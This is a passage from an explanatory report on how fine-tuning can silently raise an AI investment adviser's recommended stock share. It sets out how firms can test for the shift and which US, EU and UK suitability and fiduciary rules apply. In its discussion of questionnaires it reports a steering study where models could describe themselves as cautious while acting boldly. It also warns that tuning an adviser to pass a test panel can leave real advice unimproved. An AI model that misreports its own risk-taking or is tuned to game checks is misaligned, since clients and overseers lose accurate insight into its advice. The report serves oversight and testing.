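| New, if only less risk-averse | 4% | $71,400 | 65% |
| New, if some of both | 4.5% | $69,100 | 65% |

A useful cross-check is to include the forecast in the allocation question: "Assume that stocks will beat cash by 4% a year, with a volatility of 16%. How much should this client hold?" Buchanan and Foster stated returns and volatilities so that differences in models' choices would reflect preferences and not beliefs. The new version's forecast probably caused the change if it goes back to 52% under that assumption, and probably didn't if it still recommends 65%.

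There is some evidence that stating the odds removes the effect of a model's beliefs. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chances of events such as passing an exam, and separately for the chances of the opposite. All 16 gave pairs of answers that did not add up to 100%. When the question stated the odds, every model repeated them and the distortion disappeared.

Published estimates of models' risk aversion may also fail to separate the two. Choukhmane and colleagues inferred γ from the advice in their simulations and got 5.3 for both GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. They had to assume what stocks would earn and used historical returns, so a model's optimism about stocks would appear as a lower γ. Two versions could also share a γ of 5.3 if the newer one were both more optimistic and more averse to risk. The estimate also depends on the method. GPT-5.2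 recommended about 65% in stocks on average, which would give a γ of 2.4 under Merton's rule with Tarn Hill's premium and volatility. The estimate of 5.3 is higher partly because the researchers' simulation counts future wages, which work somewhat like a bond, so an investor with the same γ can hold more stocks. Tarn Hill can compare its two versions by one method, but it should not compare its own γ with one from a different method.

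Merton's rule helps identify possible causes, but no one has shown that language models follow it. Ameriks and colleagues found that even people follow such theory only weakly. Models also use rules of thumb. In Choukhmane and colleagues' simulations, 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. Tarn Hill might therefore find that the share has risen to 65% even though neither the forecast nor the guaranteed sum has changed. The fine-tuning might have changed which stock phrase or standard portfolio the model associates with a "moderate" client, and neither optimism nor risk aversion would describe that change well.

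### Gambles

Gambles with stated odds are easy to run and score, but they can fail to reveal a change in the advice. Mikaelson and colleagues, who work with the research group Rethink Priorities, offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger or smaller one, and gradually raised the sure amount until the model chose it. Most of the newer models switched when the sure amount was very close to the gamble's average payoff. The researchers suspect that these models calculate the average and choose the larger number. An adviser that does this might give the same answers before and after a fine-tune that changed its advice, and Tarn Hill would then wrongly attribute the change to the forecast.

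Results from one investment scenario support this concern. A teachers' pension fund had to choose between an investment with a certain return and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were close to neutral on most other scenarios, would accept a certain return more than a fifth below the risky investment's average. Applying Merton's rule to near-neutral answers to gambles would mean putting all of a client's money into stocks and borrowing to buy more, which these models plainly don't advise. The firm should therefore use the answers to gambles to look for changes between versions, and not put their levels into Merton's rule.

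The gamble should also resemble the client's situation. The share of the average payoff that Claude Sonnet 5 would give up for certainty grew from about 10% to 24% as that average rose from $10 to $10 million. Some models also choose differently for themselves than for someone else. On a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, Kimi K3 switched to the sure amount at 9.6 tokens when playing for itself and 7.8 when playing for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5 in both cases. A model's choice on a $20 coin toss for itself may therefore be a poor guide to how it treats a client's savings.

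Most frontier models switch abruptly, always taking the gamble when the guaranteed amount is below some threshold and never when it is above. A single question can therefore miss a change if both versions' thresholds lie on the same side of the amount offered. In Tarn Hill's example the guaranteed sums differ by about $4,300, so the firm should offer amounts from perhaps $60,000 to $80,000 in steps of $1,000.

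### Forecasts

The firm can check a model's forecasts against past returns, but the result depends on what it asks the model to predict. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 predicted gains in about 70% of cases, while prices rose in 51%. Their forecasts were also too small, typically around 40% of the actual move. These models would look very optimistic if the firm counted how often they predicted gains, but their average forecast might be much closer to the actual average return. Merton's rule uses the average, so Tarn Hill should ask for the size of the expected return as well as its direction.

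Cho and Koshiyama's optimism score is a better measure of inconsistency than of optimism. They add a model's estimates of success and failure and subtract 100, so a model that gives 60% for success and 50% for failure scores +10. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive scores, from about 4 to 17, which they interpret as optimism. But a model that overrates whatever outcome it is asked about would also score above zero, and a model that answers 70% and 30% when the true chances are even would score zero, although it is clearly optimistic. The score is still useful for comparing versions of a model, because further training changed it substantially. Among the models with versions from before and after the developer's later training, it rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models.

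Even a good forecast test shows only what the model forecasts when asked directly. The model may use a more optimistic forecast when it builds a portfolio. The cross-check with a stated premium helps with this problem because it changes the assumption in the allocation request itself.

### Questionnaires

Many firms already have an investor questionnaire that they could give to the model, as Cho and colleagues did with Schwab's. Schwab's questionnaire has two questions on investment horizon and five on risk tolerance. The average risk score was 24.7 for GPT-4o, 20.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19.7 for Llama 3.1. GPT-4o's answers varied the most, and Gemini's barely varied. All three models nearly always gave answers that described a long-term investor.

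The researchers then gave the models personas. Each model scored between 9 and 11 as a "risk-averse" person and between 34 and 39 as a "risk-seeking" one. GPT-4o scored 29.9 as an investor in their 20s and 19.9 as one in their 50s. Its score also rose from 13.2 with below-average wealth to 29.6 with above-average wealth. These changes are much larger than the 5-point gap between the models' default scores, so the default score is a poor guide to what a model will recommend once it has information about the client. Some of the questions also make no sense for a language model, such as which investments the respondent owns or has owned.

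A more serious problem is that a model's answers about itself can change separately from its behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this by steering four small open models. They measured behaviour with two games in which a player can keep going for a larger reward but risks losing, and self-description with two psychological questionnaires. A steering direction derived from descriptions of risk-taking people clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the behaviour in none. A direction derived from the model's own choices in a game changed the behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on the questionnaire answers. Combining the two kinds of direction could make a model describe itself as cautious while it played boldly.

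This result seems to conflict with the accurate self-descriptions that Bozoukov and colleagues found after training. The methods may explain the difference, since training on many examples can change several things in a model at once, while steering adds a single direction. Neither experiment used investment advice, but an adviser could fill in a questionnaire cautiously and still recommend 65% in stocks, and the client would receive that recommendation. The behavioural directions also kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers tried them on the other game.

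### Wording and familiar panels

Wording can affect the result of any of these tests. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded one gamble dozens of ways. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed their answers, but Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by about 0.9 tokens on a gamble worth 10, even with the most extreme fifth of the rewordings excluded. In Cho and Koshiyama's tests, one extra sentence of good or bad news moved estimates of success by 7 to 15 points. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended more stocks when they added a statement that the client was a man and left the request otherwise unchanged.

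Using the same wording each time removes this variation from the comparison, but the result then applies only to that wording. Tarn Hill should write each profile in several ways, such as a list, a worried message and an excited one, and report the shift for each. If the shift appears only in the excited messages, the firm has a clue to its cause.

A panel also becomes less useful if developers train on it. Bakshi and colleagues warn that a firm could tune its adviser to pass their test without improving the advice real clients get, so they released their method and recommend that firms test on their own returning clients. This can happen unintentionally. If Tarn Hill's engineers try ten fine-tunes and keep the one that changes the panel's answers least, that model may be less stable on other clients. The firm can guard against this by withholding some clients from the engineers and using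 them only for the final comparison. It also has to run the old version on those clients before retiring it.

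## Deciding who owes the client a duty

A test panel can show that the advice to the same client has moved from 52% to 65% in stocks. Whether anyone has to act on that change depends on who legally gave the advice. The client sees a chat window whether the firm behind it is a registered adviser, a broker, a bank, a broker that only carries out orders from the client's own AI agent, or a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot. American law gives each of these firms different duties. In the EU and the UK, the duties depend more on the content of the answer than on the kind of firm that provides it.

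### A registered adviser with its own model

The *Investment Advisers Act of 1940* is the main American statute on paid investment advice. It defines an investment adviser as a person who is in the business of advising others, for compensation, on the value of securities, such as stocks, bonds and shares in funds, or on whether to buy or sell them.

If Tarn Hill is registered under the Act and charges clients for advice on which funds to hold, it owes them fiduciary duties of care and loyalty, whether a person or a model wrote the advice. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a law firm's analysis, concludes that recommendations from an AI system are still investment advice, and that the advisory firm and its professionals are responsible for them. The model itself cannot be the adviser, because "person" in the Act means a human being or a company. Tarn Hill's duties therefore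 cover the 65% as fully as they covered the 52%, even though the firm only wanted a warmer tone.

An adviser that recommended percentages without naming a fund would probably still fall under the Act. Under 1987 staff guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, advice to put set percentages of a client's assets into particular kinds of investment counts as specific investment advice.

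In Europe, recommending percentages alone may not count as regulated advice. MiFID II defines investment advice as giving a client personal recommendations about transactions in financial instruments. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on her circumstances. It must also concern a particular instrument, such as a named fund, and a recommendation issued only to the public does not count. The UK kept this definition when it left the EU. "Put 65% in stocks" is therefore generic, while "put 65% in this index fund" is a personal recommendation if it is based on the client's answers. Tarn Hill's adviser picks from a menu of funds, so it would be giving regulated advice in London or Paris too. A European tool that recommended only percentages could raise the share in stocks from 52% to 65% without giving regulated advice at either figure.

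### A broker whose tool makes recommendations

Brokers carry out customers' trades, and many also suggest them. The Advisers Act does not cover a broker whose advice is "solely incidental" to that business and who receives no special compensation for it. Such a broker instead comes under Regulation Best Interest, a 2019 SEC rule. It requires the broker to act in a retail customer's best interest, but only when recommending a securities transaction or an investment strategy.

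The SEC decides case by case whether a communication is a recommendation. It considers whether an investor could reasonably take the communication as a call to action, and whether it would influence the investor to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely the broker tailors the communication to one customer, the more likely it is to count. In 2001 the brokers' self-regulatory body, now called FINRA, applied this approach to examples from websites. It concluded that a search tool that let customers sort stocks by objective criteria did not make recommendations, but a tool that took in a customer's age, finances and risk tolerance and returned a list of specific securities did. An AI adviser that reads a questionnaire and names funds closely resembles the tool that did.

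Some brokers try to avoid this result by contract. Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, offers an AI assistant called Cortex to subscribers of its Gold plan. The assistant draws on the customer's portfolio, can show her personalised content before she asks, and fills in an order ticket for her to confirm. Yet Robinhood (2026) denies in the assistant's terms that any of Cortex's answers are investment advice or recommendations.

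Robinhood's position has some merit, since the ticket reflects what the customer asked for and no order goes through until she taps a button. But the SEC's test depends on how a reasonable investor would understand the answer, and federal securities law voids any contract term that waives compliance with it. The disclaimer therefore can't cancel a duty that the assistant's answers have already created, though it is evidence of how customers should have understood the assistant. A broker that takes special compensation for advice also loses its exclusion from the Advisers Act. The Gold fee may not count as special compensation, because it also pays for many other services.

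### A bank

The Act also leaves out banks, except when they advise a registered investment company such as a mutual fund. A bank that ran Tarn Hill's model itself and gave a retail client the same 65% would not be an investment adviser under the Act.

A bank might still be a fiduciary under banking law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, treats a bank as a fiduciary when the bank charges a fee for investment advice or has discretion over a customer's investments. Free advice to a depositor who makes her own decisions may fall outside both regimes, although general consumer protection law still applies. Many banks sell investments through a brokerage affiliate, whose recommendations come under Regulation Best Interest. The exclusion covers only the bank and its holding company, so if a bank owned Tarn Hill as a separate company, Tarn Hill would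 still have to register.

Three chat windows in one banking app could therefore be subject to three different duties, even though the same model answers in all of them, so an examiner should first find out which legal entity runs each one. The type of entity matters less in the EU and the UK, where a bank that makes personal recommendations must follow essentially the same conduct rules as any other investment firm.

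### A broker that lets customers connect their own agent

In 2026 several retail brokers began letting AI agents place trades. *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), an article from the financial comparison site Finder, gives dates for the first four launches below.

| Firm | Tool | Date in 2026 | Where the agent comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Agents | 31 March | Public's own app |
| Robinhood | Agentic Trading | 27 May | The customer connects one |
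| Coinbase, a crypto exchange | Coinbase for Agents | 11 June | The customer connects one |
| SoFi | Composer | Late June | SoFi's own app, following strategies set in advance |
| Robinhood | Robinhood Agents | Announced 29 September | Robinhood's own app, using outside models |

Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, adds that eToro and Public also let customers connect agents of their own.

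Robinhood (2026) launched a tool in May that lets a customer link an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT to a separate account, where it can trade only the money she has put there. She can let it trade without asking her first. Robinhood states in its disclosures that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents and that the customer bears all the risk. About 200,000 customers had opened such accounts by the latest count Finder gives, and their trades totaled more than $1.6 billion, or roughly $8,000 per account.

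A broker in this position has a good argument that it recommends nothing, because the customer chose the agent and the agent chose the trade. The broker still has to execute orders properly and keep records, but Regulation Best Interest does not cover trades that customers think of themselves. SEC staff made a similar distinction for crypto trading software in April 2026. According to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026), the staff will not object if providers of such software operate without registering as brokers, provided they meet 12 conditions, including having no discretion over trades. Providers that make investment recommendations do not qualify. The statement isn't about AI agents, but a broker could cite it by analogy.

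The argument is weaker for an agent that the broker supplies. In September Robinhood (2026) announced one inside its own app, with market data, tools and access to the customer's portfolio. Robinhood chooses which models to offer. In the demonstration Roberts saw, they were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Buchanan and Foster found that models differ in risk aversion, so a customer who picks a model is also picking an attitude to risk, probably without knowing it.

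Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice and compares following one to asking the internet or a friend. Unlike a friend's suggestions, the agent's arrive inside the broker's app, and Robinhood plans to charge for most use of the models. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, promotes the built-in agent as ready to review a portfolio and trade, but the small print below still describes third-party agents that Robinhood does not recommend. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release contract for employees who tested the agent, describes it more exactly, as a "first-party experience" that runs on another company's model, and attributes the output to that model and not to Robinhood. Customers did not sign that version. If the agent reads a customer's holdings and then names a stock to buy, it is hard to deny that somebody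 has made a recommendation, and Robinhood is the only registered broker involved.

Robinhood's built-in agent needs the customer's approval before each trade unless she turns that setting off, in which case the agent chooses when to trade. The SEC said in 2019 that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account gives more than incidental advice and so counts as an investment adviser. Under EU and UK law, the same activity would be portfolio management, which requires authorisation and carries its own suitability duty. Both approaches depend on a firm holding the discretion, but a customer who connected her own agent and wrote its instructions may hold it herself.

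### The letter to the SEC

On 23 June 2026 Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, raised these problems in a letter to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. They object that brokers' disclaimers leave it unclear who is responsible, and that AI developers have worked largely outside securities regulation while their systems make or enable investment decisions for the public. Five colleagues also signed the letter, though the press release from Rep. Bill Foster's office, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), lists six.

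Four of the letter's 13 questions are about who has which obligations. Foster and Sherman ask whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's obligations, and what obligations and liability the developer bears. They also ask when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether agents or their providers must act in the user's best interest. Under the Advisers Act, at least, any duty to register would fall on whoever develops or runs the agent, not on the agent itself.

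Answers to the letter were due by 31 July. The SEC does not appear to have published any, and at the end of September Roberts still described liability as an open question. Another of the 13 questions is whether the SEC has enough authority or needs new legislation, which is relevant to the plans to extend the rules to AI agents.

### A general-purpose chatbot

Suppose the client consults a general-purpose chatbot instead of a financial firm. She tells it her age, savings and worries, and it suggests putting 65% in stocks and names two funds.

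The company behind the chatbot might claim the Advisers Act's exclusion for publishers, which covers any "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". In the leading case, *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after his criminal convictions and tried to stop him from publishing investment newsletters. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Lowe. It interpreted a "bona fide" publication as a genuine one that offers disinterested commentary rather than promotion. It found the newsletters' circulation "general and regular" because Lowe offered them to the public on a schedule not timed to market events. The Court held that the Act was meant for people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns", in writing or in speech, whereas Lowe's newsletters gave every subscriber the same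 opinions.

A chatbot's answer to this client goes only to her and depends on what she has disclosed, so it is neither general nor public. The closest comparison in the case is a telephone line that Lowe had planned for subscribers who wanted personal advice. The trial court did not allow it, and Lowe did not contest that part of the ruling, so the Supreme Court did not have to rule on it.

The chatbot company has other defences. It sells a general-purpose tool and may never describe itself as an adviser. Subscribers pay the same whether or not they ask about investments, and many users pay nothing. The company's relationship with users also has little of the person-to-person, fiduciary character that the Court associated with advisers. The Court read the publisher's exclusion broadly, partly because Congress had wanted to avoid licensing the press, and a company that needed a licence before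 its chatbot could discuss shares would surely raise the same free-speech objection.

Some of these defences are weaker than they look. In the 1987 guidance, SEC staff count any economic benefit as compensation, including a fee that also covers other services, and treat anyone who gives specific investment advice more than rarely as being in the advice business. A popular chatbot must do that many times a day. The free-speech argument is harder to assess, because the Court protected impersonal publishing but left the constitutional question undecided. The personal answer looks more like advice than publishing, so the company's better defence is that it isn't in the advice business, though that defence would weaken if the company promoted the chatbot for investing or connected it to users' portfolios.

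Under the European test, the answer is a personal recommendation because it names two specific funds and draws on the client's details. A disclaimer that this is not financial advice would not help much, because a recommendation based on her circumstances counts as one even if nobody presents it as suitable. The company could still argue that investment services are not its regular business. British law, oddly, covers more kinds of advice when the company is unauthorised. An authorised firm generally gives regulated advice only when it makes a personal recommendation, while an unauthorised company may need permission to give any advice on the merits of buying a particular investment, if it does so by way of business.

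### The model supplier

The company that causes a shift may not be any of these. If Tarn Hill rents its model and the supplier's update moves the advice from 52% to 65%, the supplier has not advised the client. Tarn Hill pays for a general service, and the supplier may not know that the model recommends portfolios. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, lists the agent's developer, the platform and the firm that licenses the tool as possible advisers when an autonomous system advises retail users. The lawyers think the SEC may settle the matter one enforcement case at a time, with years of litigation. Debevoise adds that a developer could count as a broker if it designs, runs or sells a tool for placing other people's trades, but that description fits the supplier of a general-purpose model poorly.

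Fraud law is a weak substitute because many fraud claims require intent, which is absent when the AI's attitude to risk shifts by accident. Tarn Hill may have rights against the supplier under their contract, but those rights belong to Tarn Hill, not to its clients.

Tarn Hill, which owes the client a fiduciary duty, may therefore not know that the model has changed. The supplier does know, but it probably owes her nothing under adviser law. A customer who has connected her own agent to a brokerage account is worse off. Her broker has disclaimed any supervision of the agent, and the supplier has probably never become her adviser. If an update makes the agent take more risk overnight, the account's terms treat the riskier trades as her own decisions.

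## Testing the changed advice against suitability and best-interest rules

Tarn Hill is a registered adviser, so it owes a duty of care to the client whose recommended share of stocks rose from 52% to 65%. Under the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), an adviser must understand the client's objectives, which for an ordinary investor means asking about her finances, experience and goals. It must then reasonably believe that its advice is in her best interest. In forming that belief, it should consider whether it is recommending investments only to clients who "can and are willing to tolerate the risks", a phrase that covers both risk capacity and risk tolerance. According to a footnote, the duty also applies to robo-advisers.

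Tarn Hill cannot defend itself by showing that nobody there meant to change the advice, because the SEC can enforce the duty under a section of the Advisers Act that requires only negligence.

A broker would come under Regulation Best Interest instead. The care obligation in eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the government's online copy of the rule, has three parts. Using reasonable diligence, care and skill, the broker must:

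1. understand the risks, rewards and costs of a recommendation, and have a reasonable basis to believe that it could be in the best interest of at least some retail customers;
2. have a reasonable basis to believe that it is in the best interest of this particular customer, given her investment profile, and does not put the broker's interest ahead of hers;
3. have a reasonable basis to believe that a series of recommended trades is not excessive and is in her best interest when taken together.

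A recommendation of 65% in stocks easily passes the first test, since it would suit many people. The relevant test here is the second, which depends on the customer's investment profile, including age, financial situation, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. The third could become relevant if the firm discovered the shift and reversed it, because a client who followed the advice both times would have paid for two rounds of trades that no change in her circumstances justified.

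FINRA's *2111. Suitability* sets nearly the same three tests as Regulation Best Interest, but it requires a recommendation to be "suitable" rather than "in the best interest" of the customer. FINRA calls the tests reasonable-basis, customer-specific and quantitative suitability. The rule also forbids a recommendation unless the broker reasonably believes that the customer has the financial ability to meet the commitment. Since June 2020 the rule has not applied where Regulation Best Interest does, so it now matters mainly for institutions and other customers who are not retail investors. FINRA's guidance on the rule still provides a useful definition of risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for greater potential returns. A client who says she is comfortable with risk has therefore described her willingness but not her ability.

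None of these tests has a special version for AI. *GenAI*, FINRA's 2026 guidance on generative AI, describes FINRA's rules as intended to be technologically neutral.

### March's advice is not part of the test

Each of these rules tests a recommendation against the client's situation. Regulation Best Interest applies "at the time the recommendation is made", and FINRA applies its suitability rule to each recommendation separately. If a client asks in April, the firm has to show that 65% suits her then. It does not have to explain why the same model would have recommended 52% in March, and if she first arrives in April, there is no earlier figure to explain. An examiner who had only the April files could apply every test correctly without learning that the model had changed.

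European law starts from the same comparison. Article 25 of MiFID II requires a firm to find out about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance), so that it can recommend what is suitable for her. *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, goes further for firms that automate their advice. These firms should document the purpose and design of their algorithms, write a test plan with test cases and results, keep records of changes, and review the advice that clients receive. They should also have procedures for detecting errors and for suspending advice if an error is likely to make it unsuitable, and someone should sign off that all these steps have been taken.

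ESMA says this testing is meant to keep the suitability assessment consistent. That is close to comparing a new version of a model with the old one, but the guidelines don't call for giving both versions the same clients. They also fit language models poorly in places. For example, staff who define an automated tool should understand the "rationale, risks and rules" behind its algorithms, but nobody at Tarn Hill can state the rule by which its adviser turns "moderate" into 52%. The guidelines are not themselves law, but national regulators and firms must make every effort to comply with them.

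A European client who already holds 52% in stocks has another protection. Advice to sell bonds and buy stocks is usually advice to switch investments, and the firm must be able to show that the expected benefits of a switch exceed its costs. For a retail client, it must explain this in a written report before the trade. ESMA's examples of possible reasons include a change in the client's circumstances, a change in the market, and a closer match with her risk objectives. Nothing has changed for Tarn Hill's client or in the market, so the firm would have to argue in writing that 65% matches her objectives better than the 52% it recommended a month earlier. This rule doesn't protect a new client, because she has nothing to switch from.

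The UK kept the European tests. Under *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, the British version of the detailed EU rules, a recommendation must meet the client's objectives, including her risk tolerance, and she must be financially able to bear the risks. Better Regulation's *Article 54 Assessment of suitability and suitability reports* reproduces the provision that keeps the firm responsible when a system automates the advice. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, hosts the 2018 edition of ESMA's guidelines, which covers robo-advice. The 2023 edition came out after the UK left the EU.

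The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, adds a broader obligation to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must avoid causing them foreseeable harm, support them in pursuing their financial objectives, and monitor the outcomes they get. A firm that tracked the average stock allocation for its moderate clients would notice a jump in April that a reviewer reading files one by one could easily miss. However, the Duty does not specify that measure, so the firm would have to think of tracking it.

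### Tarn Hill's band

No regulator sets a stock percentage for moderate clients, so Tarn Hill has chosen its own range of 40% to 60%. Suppose the old version's recommendations to these clients were spread evenly over that range, and the fine-tune then raised all of them by 13 percentage points. Every recommendation that had been above 47% would now be above 60%. Those recommendations covered 13 of the range's 20 points, so 65% of moderate clients would now be outside it. A 5-point rise would push out only the 25% of clients who had been above 55%.

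| Rise in the share of stocks | New range | Outside the band | Inside it, but bolder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 42–62% | 10% | 90% |
| 5 points | 45–65% | 25% | 75% |
| 13 points | 53–73% | 65% | 35% |
| 20 points | 60–80% | 100% | 0% |

A rise pushes a proportion of clients out of the band equal to the size of the rise divided by the width of the band. With a band of 45–55% and clients spread evenly across it as before, a 5-point rise would push out half the clients instead of a quarter. A firm that widens its band to avoid false alarms therefore also lets larger shifts through.

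The figures would change if the old recommendations were distributed differently. If they clustered around 50% and thinned out steadily towards both edges of the range, the 5-point rise would push out 12.5% of clients and the 13-point rise 75.5%. Rounding also affects the figures. Without web search, between 89% and 100% of the percentages that Ross and Lo's models gave were multiples of five. If Tarn Hill's adviser had recommended only 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, equally often, a 5-point rise would push out only the clients who had been at 60%, a fifth of the total.

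The way a firm corrects breaches of the band can hide the problem. Suppose its software cuts every recommendation above 60% stocks back to 60%. After the 13-point rise, the final recommendations contain no breaches, yet the average share of stocks has risen from 50% to 58.8%. The firm therefore needs to count how often the software cut a recommendation.

The band is Tarn Hill's own standard, not a legal one. A recommendation above it makes it harder for the firm to defend a reasonable belief that the advice is suitable, but the firm might still justify 62% for a client with a secure income and a long horizon. A figure inside the band does not prove that the advice is suitable either. ESMA warns that tools that classify clients broadly are not fit for purpose, and a band that treats all "moderate" clients alike might be such a tool.

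ESMA also recommends asking a client how large a loss she would accept over a given period, rather than whether she feels comfortable with risk. Suppose Tarn Hill's client says she could accept losing 22% of her savings in a bad year, which the firm defines as a 40% fall in stocks. If everything else holds its value, she can have at most 55% in stocks, because 40% of 55% is 22%. The old recommendation of 52% is within her limit. A 5-point rise to 57% is still inside the band, but she would lose 22.8% in a bad year. That recommendation is hard to defend given her answer, and she can object to it without knowing anything about the model's history.

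### Bolder advice inside the band

It is harder to judge whether the firm has breached its duty to act in a client's best interest when she has set no such limit and 57% looks as reasonable for her as 52%. The adviser recommends 57% only because of a fine-tune whose effect on risk nobody examined.

Tarn Hill would start with the SEC's *Staff Bulletin*, a set of questions and answers on the care obligations of brokers and advisers. In it, SEC staff describe the test as "an objective evaluation" of the advice and the investor's profile at the time. If a human adviser could properly have recommended 57%, the firm can argue that a model can too, regardless of how it reached that figure. Human advisers also change their minds, and none of these rules requires them to account for what they would have recommended a month before. It would also be odd if Tarn Hill's client had a complaint but a client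 with an identical portfolio at another firm did not, only because that firm's model had always recommended 57%.

The firm might add that it did not have to write down its reasons. Under FINRA's guidance on Rule 2111, suitability does not depend on documentation, and recommending an ordinary investment such as a large company's shares generally requires none. The same is presumably true of a broad index fund.

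The client would reply that the rules cover how a firm reaches its advice as well as the advice itself. They require the firm's belief in its advice to have a reasonable basis, and Regulation Best Interest also requires diligence, care and skill in making the recommendation. After the fine-tune, Tarn Hill still believed the advice was sound, but its evidence came from its experience with the old version, which was a different model.

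She could also use the bulletin. SEC staff want firms to compare reasonably available alternatives while forming a recommendation, not after settling on one. When a firm recommends something riskier than the alternatives, it should consider whether a less risky one would fit the investor's profile. The old 52% was such an alternative, since it used the same funds at lower risk and the firm had recommended it until the change. Nobody weighed 57% against it. The model's written reasons might suggest that the model did, but Chen and colleagues found such explanations unreliable.

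The SEC describes an adviser's duty as adopting the client's "goals, objectives, or ends". The additional 5 points came from examples written to make the adviser sound friendlier and had nothing to do with those ends.

For a single client, the firm probably has the better argument, if it can justify 57% from her circumstances. The bulletin has no legal force, and the SEC expressly allows judgement about what is reasonable. The argument is much weaker for the client base as a whole. Three-quarters of moderate clients are still in the band, but all of them are 5 points higher than before, and nothing happened to them that would explain it, so a separate set of good reasons for each client would look contrived.

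An examiner who wanted to challenge the shift would therefore do better to review the firm's procedures than to dispute one client's 57%. Regulation Best Interest separately requires a broker to maintain and enforce written procedures reasonably designed to achieve compliance. A broker can breach this requirement without making an unsuitable recommendation. SEC rules also require registered advisers to have written compliance procedures.

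A later review would only partly help Tarn Hill. If in May it examines the shift and concludes that 57% suits its moderate clients, it has a reasonable basis from then on. For April's clients, it would have to argue that good reasons existed at the time, although nobody had thought of them. That argument works only if "a reasonable basis to believe" means that a sensible person could have held the belief on that basis, even if nobody did. The rules' texts do not say whether this reading applies to a model, and the question seldom matters with a human broker, who can be asked what she was thinking.

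### What the model does with the client's finances

Even the firm's best argument depends on the model having taken account of the client's whole profile. The April 2026 study by Ross and Lo gives some reason to doubt this. They asked four OpenAI models to divide each invented client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. The profiles varied in age, income, savings, debt, number of dependants, investment experience, time horizon, education, marital status and risk tolerance, which had four levels from conservative to aggressive.

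The researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each kind of asset and calculated the share of the predictive weight that each fact carried, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the shares adding up to one. Their measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

The score equals 1 if one fact determines the whole recommendation, and 1/k if k facts count equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for stocks, about what one fact with an 88% share produces by itself. The statistical model explained 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's stock recommendations, so the score describes GPT-4o's behaviour fairly well.

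| Model | Weight of stated risk tolerance in the stock allocation | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |

When GPT-5.4 decided how much to hold in cash and savings, the client's liquid assets carried the most weight, at 29.8% without web search and 47.7% with it. But the share of stocks mainly determines how much a client can lose, and her own statement about risk dominated that decision in all four models.

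Ross and Lo conclude that current models are probably not suitable as financial advisers, and that advice which depends on one dominant fact fails the legal standard. Their conclusion goes further than the rules. FINRA lets the importance of each factor vary with the case, and all the rules apply to particular recommendations, not to the pattern across a thousand of them. Ross and Lo also note that Fieberg and colleagues, who tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles, found the same reliance on stated tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate.

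Davies reasons that the lower of a client's risk tolerance and risk capacity should decide how much risk she takes. A model that follows her tolerance therefore gets the right answer when she can afford more risk than she wants. It goes wrong when a client wants more risk than she can afford, as the retired teacher who enjoys speculation does. Advice that accurately reflects the teacher's stated tolerance can still fail the SEC's requirement that she "can" tolerate the risk and the European requirement that she be able to bear the losses.

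The same clients are the most exposed when a model's attitude to risk shifts. Suppose two nurses describe themselves as moderate investors, but one is 30 years from retirement and the other is two. If the model relies mostly on the word "moderate", fine-tuning that makes it associate the word with more risk will probably make both recommendations riskier by a similar amount. If the market falls, the younger nurse can wait for it to recover, while the older one may have to sell when prices are lowest. This is an inference, since Ross and Lo compared different models, not versions of the same one.

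A change could also alter which facts the model uses. GPT-4o relied much more on stated tolerance than GPT-5.4 did, so a firm that moved from one to the other might see little change in its average recommendation but a large change in what individual clients are recommended. A band that depends only on the risk label would not reveal this. Tarn Hill's test panel could reveal it if the panel included pairs like the two nurses, who give the same answer about risk but have different horizons or savings. The firm would then compare the gap between each pair's recommendations under the old and new versions. A smaller gap under the new version would mean that it gives less weight to capacity.

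### What the suitability file contains

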